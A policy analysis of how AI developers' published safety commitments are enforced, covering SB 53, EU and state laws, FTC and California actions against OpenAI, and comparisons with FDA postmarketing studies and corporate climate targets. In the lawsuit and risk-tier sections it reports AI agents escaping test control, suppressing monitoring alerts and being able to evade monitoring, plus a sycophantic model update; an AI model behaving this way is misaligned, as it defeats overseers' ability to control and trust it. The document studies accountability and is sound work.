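A company can also change its framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and justify it, but sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone's approval. The law would have prohibited a company from weakening its framework without disclosing it, but would not have stopped Anthropic from removing its promise to pause, since Anthropic published its reasons the same day.

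SB 53 gives the state evidence that outside auditors lack. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years. Employees who work on the most serious safety risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't request these summaries or the employees' reports, so the state could learn of a broken promise without outsiders finding out.

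### The missing risk tiers for Astra

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". In September, the group made a broader accusation about three more releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra.

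This accusation concerns the risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI named as its framework for SB 53. The tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Forlini reports that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for any of the three releases. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies may choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

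The case is harder to prove than it seems, because OpenAI never plainly promised to publish a tier for each model. Its framework says that OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. Both statements describe internal work, so OpenAI could have given Astra a tier in every category without publishing the results.

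Other passages help the Midas Project more. OpenAI wrote, without any such qualification, that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also wrote that it documents its results in its SB 53 transparency report, which the law requires to summarize the assessments and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under the framework, it had to publish a summary, and if it made no such assessment, it didn't follow the framework. The Midas Project therefore has a better legal complaint about a missing assessment than about a missing number.

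OpenAI could answer that the long sections on alignment and monitoring in the Astra card are the summary, since SB 53 doesn't require any particular heading. That is a reasonable defence, but those sections leave out which of its loss-of-control tiers OpenAI thinks the model belongs in. Readers need to know the tier because of the UK AI Security Institute's finding on Astra's ability to evade monitoring. In the second tier, a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including checks on its chain of thought. In the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control.

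The missing tier for cyberattacks matters much less. OpenAI's description of the third tier closely matches its definition of Critical, the rating it gave Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, so readers can infer the tier.

OpenAI also promised in the framework to publish details of its assessments when it launches a model. It partly kept this commitment for Astra, publishing extensive results on cyberattacks and biology but no estimate of the risk of losing control.

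Forlini reports that OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. The company added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. Neither point explains the missing tiers. SB 53 may also cover OpenAI's reply, because the law separately prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

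Even if the accusation is right, the penalty would be small. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million. If it counted each of the three tiered categories separately for every release, the maximum would be $9 million, or about 0.001% of the $730 billion valuation Gallagher gives. A public finding that OpenAI broke its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

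California has acted against OpenAI since then, but apparently not over the tiers. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the Attorney General's office announced at the end of September that it had demanded information from OpenAI about incidents involving its models, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI in November under other laws.

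In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* says the company's proposals included independent audits. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal assessments could have settled the question about Astra quickly.

### A thin document for the law and a fuller one for the public

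Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 53 doesn't require it to follow. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to pass.

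Gallagher can only infer that motive, and there are ordinary reasons to keep two documents. Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy every few months, and the policy includes goals the company may not reach. If missing a goal could lead to a lawsuit, the company would have good reason to remove such goals, and the public might be left with only the thinner document.

When Anthropic removed its promise to pause, California had no obvious claim against the company under SB 53, because the promise was not in its legal framework. Gallagher calls this a failure that current laws can't address.

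OpenAI has made the same division. It says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". These include the rule on halting development of a Critical model, which OpenAI only partly kept with Astra. OpenAI left this rule out of the governance framework, so breaking it probably doesn't violate SB 53. The Attorney General would have a case if OpenAI had misled the public about what it did.

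The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose before OpenAI had published the governance framework. If the same argument arose today, the division would also allow OpenAI to reply that the disputed sentence isn't in the document SB 53 obliges it to follow.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles California's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and proposals up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that nearly all of them require developers to assess severe risks, reduce them and publish a framework explaining how. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally allows 15 days. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluation after fierce opposition, so developers need only disclose whether they used it.

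Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and Meta has refused. The code requires signatories to give regulators a fuller account than the public sees, and OpenAI describes its published governance framework as only a summary of the one it keeps for the EU.

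| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | The published framework, risk summaries at release, incident reports and false statements | California's Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | New York's Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
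| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | The full framework and model reports that companies give the EU's AI Office | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has been able to fine these companies since August 2, 2026 |

The EU rules cover more of the promises in system cards because they apply to large-scale manipulation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They also require companies to continue safety work after release. OpenAI committed to considering every six months whether the report on each of its most capable models needs updating. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. OpenAI releases models often enough that it could use the second exception frequently.

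The EU rules help only indirectly to hold a company to an undated plan to study something. The Commission could ask what became of the study if the company relied on it when arguing that a risk was acceptable. It would have little reason to ask about a plan mentioned only in passing in a system card.

Illinois has gone further than California and New York. According to CSIS, its new law, S.B. 315, makes outside evaluation compulsory.

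All three state laws could still lose much of their force. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

### When is a broken promise a deception?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices whether or not a company has a safety framework. Under its 1983 policy statement, it must show that a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also show that the claim, omission or practice was material, meaning that it was likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The FTC doesn't have to prove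 that the company meant to deceive anyone.

A claim about the present is the easiest to test. If a company writes that it monitors all its AI agents, and it doesn't, the claim is false. A promise is harder to test because it can be honest and still go unfulfilled. Courts have long dealt with this problem. In an 1885 English case about a company prospectus, the judges treated the directors' stated intention as a fact they could misrepresent like any other. California's civil code likewise defines a promise made "without any intention of performing it" as a form of deceit.

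A company's failure to run a promised study doesn't by itself prove that it never intended to run it. An investigator would look for internal evidence from the time of the promise, such as an email cancelling the study a month before the company announced it, or a budget with no staff or money for it. If the company cancelled the study after announcing it, the announcement was probably honest. But the company could still mislead people later by repeating the promise or citing the study as a reason to trust the product.

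System cards pose a further problem for the FTC because few consumers read them. A company could argue that a sentence on page 150 of a technical report never affected anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. The argument is weaker if the company repeats the claim in its advertising, or if the reader is a business that studies such documents before choosing a supplier.

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the investigation had opened that summer. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC wanted material on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies as well as marketing, and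 that it planned to make senior executives testify.

The FTC asked for both marketing and internal safety records, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. An outside auditor of system cards can't make that comparison. But the FTC has not accused either company of breaking a promise, and an investigation can end without a case. It also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company breaks that order.

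### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which is specific to AI. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes a later passage in which Bonta argues that the state's laws against deceptive business practices are not new, though OpenAI's technology may be.

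According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company in fact removed safeguards during such tests, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the two-and-a-half-day attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

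No court has tested these accusations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

For Bonta, the unfair competition law has some advantages over SB 53. He doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke its framework or intended to deceive, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public. The penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, but California courts have counted violations by the number of people misled or statements made, so the total can be far higher than under SB 53. Boone reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct.

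Most of the statements described in the complaint are about safeguards OpenAI said it already had. A victory for California would therefore make companies more careful when they describe their current protections, but it might not settle what happens when they abandon a plan.

The same is true of the suit that a group of state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on October 14, alleging that the company misled users, including children, about how safe ChatGPT is. Ordinary customers see claims like these, so it should be easier to show that the claims affected someone's decision than to show that a sentence in a system card did. According to Boone, OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model. A prosecutor could quote that new promise in a later case.

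### Promises made to governments

OpenAI made some of its most enforceable promises in a negotiation. It needed California not to object to its 2025 restructuring, and that October it signed a memorandum of understanding with Attorney General Bonta's office. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the office said it had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized".

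The memorandum contains both precise and vague promises. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is strongly critical of the company, the memorandum gave the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI one year to add a director who doesn't also sit on the board of the business. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline. OpenAI therefore kept this promise. The *Report Card* agrees, but complains that the foundation did the bare minimum, since only two of its 11 directors don't sit on the business's board.

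The foundation also has to give its safety committee adequate staff and resources. A coalition of critics has questioned whether a handful of part-time directors can do the committee's job. Without a required budget or number of staff, neither side can prove its point, so the code is **no public evidence**. Bonta can ask for the figures, and he has more leverage than a reader of a system card because OpenAI made him these promises in return for something it wanted.

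The companies gave the federal government a looser promise. On September 29, 2026, leaders of the largest technology companies signed an AI accord at the White House, which Ruberry (2026) describes as "self-regulatory" in *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms*. Like the 2023 White House commitments, a voluntary accord doesn't normally let anyone sue a company for ignoring it. The FTC could still argue that a company deceived the public if it advertised its participation without intending to comply.

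In early October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps to lead, announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. The announcement followed a dispute over Anthropic's use of government systems. The chair's two roles could make the FTC quicker to act on broken promises, but they could also make its decisions depend on the president's changing views on AI.

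### What investors can claim

US securities law is more lenient about plans. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a defence when investors sue over forward-looking statements, which include management's plans for the company's products. The defence applies if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could prevent it from coming true. Without such warnings, investors must prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading.

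Google's parent company, Alphabet, could therefore announce a new safeguard and warn that technical problems might delay it. If the safeguard never appeared, investors who sued would struggle to win. They could have a case if Alphabet had said the safeguard was already working, because the defence doesn't cover statements about the present. A general warning that plans may change is also unlikely to protect a company that already knows about a specific obstacle.

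The defence doesn't cover statements made in connection with a company's first public share sale, and it applies only to private lawsuits, not to cases brought by the US financial regulator. These limits matter for OpenAI, which the *OpenAI Report Card* describes as on a path to selling shares to the public. Safety promises in the prospectus for that sale would therefore carry more legal risk than the same words in a later report.

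Investors also have to show that they lost money because of the statement. A concealed weakness that led to a major cyberattack might lower a company's share price, but a failure to study emotional reliance rarely would.

### Will liability make companies promise less?

A lawyer who reads these laws together could advise a company to promise as little as possible. SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a specific rule but not for writing a vague one. Boone reports that Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its admission that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may decide it is safer to keep such findings private.

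But saying less carries legal risks too. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of its problems and withholding details from his investigation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and risk summaries. A company also gains little legal protection by deleting an honest sentence such as "we intend to study this", since all these laws allow a company to change its mind later if it meant what it wrote.

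Before SB 53 took effect, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already found that some commitments had become weaker over time without clear justification. It also found that companies can promise much less than the best of the industry does. On risk governance, the strongest commitments from across the industry scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Competition is a more likely cause of the early changes than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

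So far, liability seems to have affected where companies put their promises more than how many they make. Anthropic published its roadmap of dated goals seven weeks after SB 53 took effect, but made it part of its voluntary policy. OpenAI kept its rule on halting development in the Preparedness Framework. The public can still read these promises and complain when a company breaks them, but the state has much less power to enforce them.

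Legislators could set minimum standards for what a framework must contain. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't want the companies to write them either. Illinois' requirement for outside evaluation partly solves this, because a company can't avoid it by careful drafting. But if the evaluators only have to compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the company can still make the test easier by promising less.

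## What has made companies in other fields finish promised work?

Like AI companies, drug companies sell products while questions about them are still open, and often promise to answer them later. US law regulates these promises far more strictly than anything in a system card. Researchers and officials have counted how often drug companies keep them, and have made similar counts for clinical trial results and corporate climate targets. The counts show which arrangements are associated with finished work, but rarely prove that the arrangements caused it.

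### Studies that drug companies owe after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises two kinds of study that a company does after its drug is approved. A **postmarketing commitment** is a study the company agrees in writing to do but is not legally required to do. A **postmarketing requirement** is a study the company is legally required to do, for example to investigate a serious risk, test the drug in children or confirm a benefit that was uncertain at approval.

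Both kinds normally have a schedule, and the company must report its progress every year. The FDA publishes the status of each open study in a searchable list. The FDA counts a study as delayed if it falls behind its original schedule, usually even if the agency has accepted that the company needs more time. If a company misses its deadline, the U.S. Code section *Reports of postmarketing studies* requires the FDA to say so on its website and, if it found the company's reasons unsatisfactory, to say that too.

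A drug company can't close a study by itself. The FDA marks a study "fulfilled" only after it has received and accepted the final report. It marks a study "released" if it agrees in writing that the work is no longer feasible or useful, or if the company has withdrawn the drug application. AI companies decide for themselves whether promised work is finished and whether it can be dropped, as Anthropic did when it retired its alignment goal.

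A public list of promised work is useful only if its records are accurate. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to review its whole backlog of unfinished studies every year. The FDA's records for its main drug centre showed 63% of these studies as not yet started, but a contractor who checked the files put the true figure at 14%, according to the FDA's web page *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. Companies had already sent in final reports for half of the studies. *The Fifteenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, also by the FDA, reports that 457 studies had no milestones or completion dates.

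By the end of 2024, the FDA had closed 98% of the 1,636 studies in the backlog, according to *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. Companies had fulfilled 72% of the studies in the main drug centre, and the FDA had released them from another 26%. The result is impressive, but it took 17 years, and many of the studies would have ended in that time without any review. Much of the early progress also came from the FDA catching up on its own work, since 565 final reports were awaiting its decision at the first review.

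### Do companies finish required studies more often than voluntary ones?

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* shows that by September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of the 316 legally required studies set up in the 2018 fiscal year, and 69% of the 100 voluntary ones. Another 24% of the required studies were delayed, compared with 10% of the voluntary ones. At first sight, these figures suggest that a legal duty makes companies less likely to finish promised work.

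But the two groups contain different kinds of work. The same report breaks down the studies that were still open, so readers can calculate how often each kind was behind schedule.

| Kind of study | Open in September 2024 | Behind schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required, in children | 620 | 41% |
| Required, on a safety risk | 885 | 25% |
| Required, to confirm the benefit of a drug approved early | 113 | 17% |
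| Voluntary | 386 | 20% |

Excluding studies in children, 23% of the required studies were behind schedule, close to the figure for voluntary ones. The remaining gap could easily arise because companies volunteer for work they expect to finish, while the FDA can require work they would rather avoid. Researchers would need to compare similar studies with and without the legal duty to learn whether the duty itself helps.

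Voluntary commitments also tend to be less demanding. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that only 15% of those attached to drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 were clinical studies. Most of the others concerned product quality. The FDA leaves manufacturing commitments out of its annual figures, but some of the voluntary work it does count may still be easier than a trial in patients.

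Companies don't always report their progress, even when they're required to. In the 2024 fiscal year, the FDA expected 750 annual updates. It received 78% on time and 9% late, and didn't receive the other 13% that year.

### Approval on condition of a later trial

The closest parallel to releasing an AI model with a known gap is the FDA's accelerated approval of drugs. The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then normally run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

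Estimates of how often these trials are late vary widely because they count different things. The FDA's figure of 17% covers all open trials, including many that aren't due for years. The health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drug applications with unfinished trials in May 2022, or 34%, had at least one trial past its planned date (HHS OIG, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) gives the best measure of follow-through because it counted only trials that were finished or due. Of 100 such trials for drugs approved between 2012 and 2021, 54 were late.

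Drug companies usually didn't abandon trials after missing a deadline. Of the 54 late obligations, they had met or been released from 27, typically about a year after the deadline. They had withdrawn the drug's approved use for another three, and the remaining 24 trials were still unfinished.

Over a longer period, almost every case is resolved. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* reports that the FDA granted 111 accelerated approvals in the programme's first two decades. Of these, 88 were later converted to ordinary approval, 18 were withdrawn, and only five were still waiting for a result. But patients take the drugs before the trial results are in, and HHS OIG estimated that two public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

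A due date helps little if it is too far off. The FDA gave the maker of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, nine years to complete its confirmatory trial, according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. Even if the company had met that deadline, patients could have waited nine years to learn whether the drug worked.

### What the 2022 reform added

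In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more control over these trials. The amended section of the U.S. Code, *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, requires the FDA to set the conditions of a required study by the day it approves the drug. These can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The FDA can also require the trial to be under way before approval, and can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if the company doesn't pursue the trial with due diligence.

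Companies must now report progress on these confirmatory trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA must promptly publish what they report. If a company doesn't finish a trial on time, an older rule allows the FDA to make it tell doctors about the missed deadline and the questions that remain unanswered.

The FDA's power to demand that a trial start early probably matters most, because the company still needs the FDA's approval at that point. The FDA's guidance treats a trial as under way if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and has made measurable progress, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*. A company that has already paid for a trial and recruited patients also has less reason to abandon it.

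Some evidence suggests that companies finish promised work sooner when they start it early. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers 102 uses of cancer drugs that moved from accelerated to full approval. Full approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not.

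Part of that gap exists because a trial that begins earlier tends to end earlier. The drugs may have differed too. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a large benefit in the confirmatory trial reached full approval sooner, so companies with promising drugs may start early and work fast. An early start still helps patients by giving them an answer sooner, but the study doesn't show that forcing a reluctant company to start early would halve the wait.

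It is also too early to judge the reform from the FDA's 2024 figures. Companies in the study by Deshmukh and colleagues had a median of 3.5 years to finish, so a typical trial for a drug approved in early 2023 would not be due until mid-2026.

The threat of withdrawal is harder to assess because regulators seldom carry it out. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* found that companies were late with 40% of their obligations to the FDA and 61% of those to the European regulator, and that both regulators rarely used their enforcement powers. Even so, 13% of all accelerated approvals up to 2021 had ended in withdrawal, and half of those withdrawals had happened since January 2021. Officials and companies were therefore already becoming stricter before the reform.

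Fines may now be a weaker threat. AgencyIQ, a regulatory news service, argues in *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* that the Supreme Court's decision in SEC v. Jarkesy largely removed the FDA's ability to impose them without going to court.

### Publishing the results of clinical trials

Because a company can finish a study and still withhold an unwelcome result, US law also sets a deadline for publishing the results of many drug and medical device trials. Whoever is responsible for the trial must register it on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public government website, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must then post a summary of the results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the trial's main question. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traces these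 duties to a 2007 law and a more detailed 2016 rule.

Registering a clinical trial puts its promised results on a list before anyone knows what they will be, so outsiders can tell when a result is missing. Researchers at the University of Oxford used this list to build the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a public website that names the sponsors of overdue trials. An auditor of AI promises has no such list and has to compile one from old system cards.

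Compliance figures for ClinicalTrials.gov can mislead because the law doesn't require every trial listed there to report results. The registry held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that most of them have no legal duty to report. An older study, *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*, found results for only 73 of 243 sampled trials, but many of the other 170 may have complied with the law.

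*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* offers a cleaner comparison, using trials that supported psychiatric and neurological drug approvals from 2005 to 2014. Sponsors posted results for all 41 trials that the 2007 law covered and for 10 of the 101 that it didn't.

The jump from 10% to 100% exaggerates the effect of the legal duty, because sponsors could not post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov until 2008. Publication in journals is a fairer test, since journals existed throughout. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a clearly positive result went unpublished or were published with a misleading interpretation. Afterwards, this happened to one of six. This is an improvement, but six trials are very few, and medical journals and universities were also pressing for openness in those years.

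Fines probably don't explain the improvement. According to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, the government could not fine sponsors for not reporting results until the 2016 rule, which came after all these approvals. But the companies had a strong reason to satisfy the FDA, because they wanted it to approve their drugs. A university with no drug to sell has less to gain, so its record could be quite different.

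These studies also can't show what effect public naming had. To measure that, researchers would have to compare sponsors the tracker named with similar ones it didn't, or check whether sponsors' behavior changed when the tracker started.

A posted result isn't necessarily accurate either. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found at least one discrepancy between the registry and the article in 74% of the late-stage trials it examined from leading journals. Some discrepancies may be trivial, but readers can find them because the registry gives them a second account to compare with the article.

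### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Corporate climate targets resemble AI companies' promises more closely, because companies mostly set them voluntarily and choose how to report on them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, Nature Climate Change) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets for 2020, using company reports to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions from its own operations or the energy it buys.

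By 2021, 633 companies (61%) had met their targets and 88 (8%) had missed them. The other 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning their targets without reporting the results. One of these 320 was the airline Finnair, which had replaced its 2020 target with new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

The follow-through rate is therefore 61% if missing results count as failures, and 88% (633 of 721) if they are excluded. The true rate is probably between the two. Jiang and colleagues could infer the outcomes of some missing targets from the companies' reported emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed. If the same proportion held for all 320 companies with missing results, about 72% of the 1,041 companies would have met their targets. A missing result was a warning sign but did not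 prove failure, since some of these companies had moved on to more ambitious targets.

The true success rate may be lower than 72%, because companies reported their own results and the researchers excluded those that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether. The pandemic explains little of why companies stopped reporting on some targets, since only 15% of those targets disappeared in 2020.

Companies faced almost no measurable penalty for missing a target. Researchers compared companies that missed with companies that succeeded, before and after the results came out, and found no significant difference in share prices, the tone of media coverage, overall environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. With only 88 failures in the sample, they could have failed to detect a small penalty. But announcing a target had brought companies better media coverage and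 higher environmental ratings, and they kept those benefits whether or not they met the target.

One reason is that few people knew about the failures. The press covered only three of the 88, and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. Of the companies that failed and whose reports the researchers found, only a third had done so. Shares in two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell about 4% and 6% more than expected around the news, and both companies then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that the public may punish companies for admitting failures while overlooking those that stay silent. Anthropic ran the same risk when it disclosed the gap in its filters against biological weapons.

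Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often than companies elsewhere, because they dropped more of them without reporting the outcome. Jiang and colleagues suggest that outside pressure may make quietly dropping a target more attractive than missing it, or that claims of success are less reliable where disclosure is voluntary. This is only a correlation, because companies face more scrutiny in some countries than others for many reasons. But a law can require a company to publish its emissions without requiring it to report what happened to a particular target, and that final report is what is most clearly missing here.

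### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, when it can refuse approval until the company has started the promised trial. No US agency approves AI models before release, so none can withhold or withdraw approval over an unfinished study. California can seek penalties under SB 53, but the company keeps its product on the market. The nearest equivalent to FDA approval is OpenAI's restructuring agreement with California, in which OpenAI made promises because it needed something from the state.

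AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so the results of a four-year trial still apply to what patients are taking. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 after 12 weeks. A four-year deadline for studying that model would be useless, and even a one-year deadline could produce a careful report on a model that few people still use. This matters less for research on how people behave. For example, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance remained relevant to later versions of ChatGPT.

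AI companies could add that research can't be scheduled the way a drug trial can. A confirmatory trial has a known treatment, a set number of patients and an agreed measure of success. When OpenAI said it would reconsider how to test persuasion, it didn't yet know what a better test would look like, so nobody could have specified the result in advance.

That objection is only partly right. A drug company promises to run a trial and report what it finds, not that the trial will succeed. An AI company could likewise promise to publish its findings by a certain date, even if its approach failed. Some studies will turn out to be pointless, but the FDA's system allows for that, and it released companies from about a quarter of the old backlog. The important difference from AI companies is that drug companies needed the FDA's agreement to drop a study.

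Drug companies also stand to gain from finishing, because a successful confirmatory trial brings full approval and secures the drug's place on the market. This may be one reason why the most beneficial cancer drugs completed the process soonest. An AI company has much less to gain from studying whether its product makes people dependent, since a reassuring result changes little and a worrying one could be expensive. It therefore has the least reason to finish the promised studies that are most likely to bring bad news.

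## What would make a promise of future safety work credible?

A promise to do unwelcome work is credible if outsiders can tell whether the company did it, someone independent checks, and the company loses more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. Each condition is weak without the others. Anyone could compare xAI's test results with its published limit on lying, but xAI lost little by exceeding the limit and released the model anyway. Even a reviewer working inside the company can't show that a study is late if the company never gave a date.

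Better checking can partly make up for small penalties. Suppose a company could save $3 million by abandoning a study, with a one-in-five chance that outsiders would notice and a $1 million fine if they did. Its expected fine would be $200,000, so abandoning the study would be cheaper than finishing it. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $15 million to make finishing the study cheaper. If outsiders were certain to notice, a fine just above $3 million would be enough. Being caught could also hurt the company's sales and reputation, so careful checking can matter even where the law allows only small fines.

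### A public register of promises

The simplest remedy is to make promises easier to check. A company could keep a public register with one entry for each promise in its system cards. Each entry could follow Wang and colleagues' recommendation that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion. They also suggest that companies report on what they did, for example six months later.

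The table describes eight fields and fills them in for OpenAI's 2024 sentence on emotional reliance. The entry is invented, but the publication dates and research findings in it are real.

| Field | What the company writes | Entry for GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | A permanent label that later cards can use | GPT-4o-1 |
| Exact text | The promise, word for word, and the date of the card | "to further study the potential for emotional reliance" (August 8, 2024) |
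| Responsible team | The team doing the work and the executive who answers for it | Safety research; head of safety |
| Due date | A day, or an event such as the next major release | August 8, 2025 |
| Evidence of completion | What the company will publish, and the least it must contain | Methods and results, whatever they are, from an analysis of real conversations and a controlled trial of at least four weeks |
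| Permitted reasons for change | When the company may delay, alter or withdraw the promise | Privacy law blocks the data, or researchers find a better design. Cost and unwelcome early results don't count. |
| Status | An outcome code and the date of the last update | Kept, March 21, 2025 |
| Closing statement | What the work found, what is missing and what happens next | Heavy users showed more signs of dependence. The studies excluded minors. By May 20, 2025, OpenAI will decide whether to run the classifiers on new versions before release. |

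The company has to write down which reasons would allow it to change a promise before it knows how the work will turn out, which makes it harder to invent an excuse later. The entry names a team and an executive but no individual researcher, because outsiders might blame a researcher who didn't control the budget.

In the same sentence, OpenAI also promised to study how voice combines with the product's other features. A register would list this promise separately, as GPT-4o-2. OpenAI's research covered only part of it, so the entry would have stayed open after March 2025, and OpenAI would have had to mention it in the GPT-5 system card that August. Without a register, OpenAI could publish good research on half of the sentence and not explain what had happened to the rest.

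Writing the closing statement would also have pushed OpenAI to decide what to do with its findings. An earlier decision might have led to a routine test for emotional reliance before October, when OpenAI introduced one. A statement sixty days after publication would still have come too late to catch the sycophantic update of April 25.

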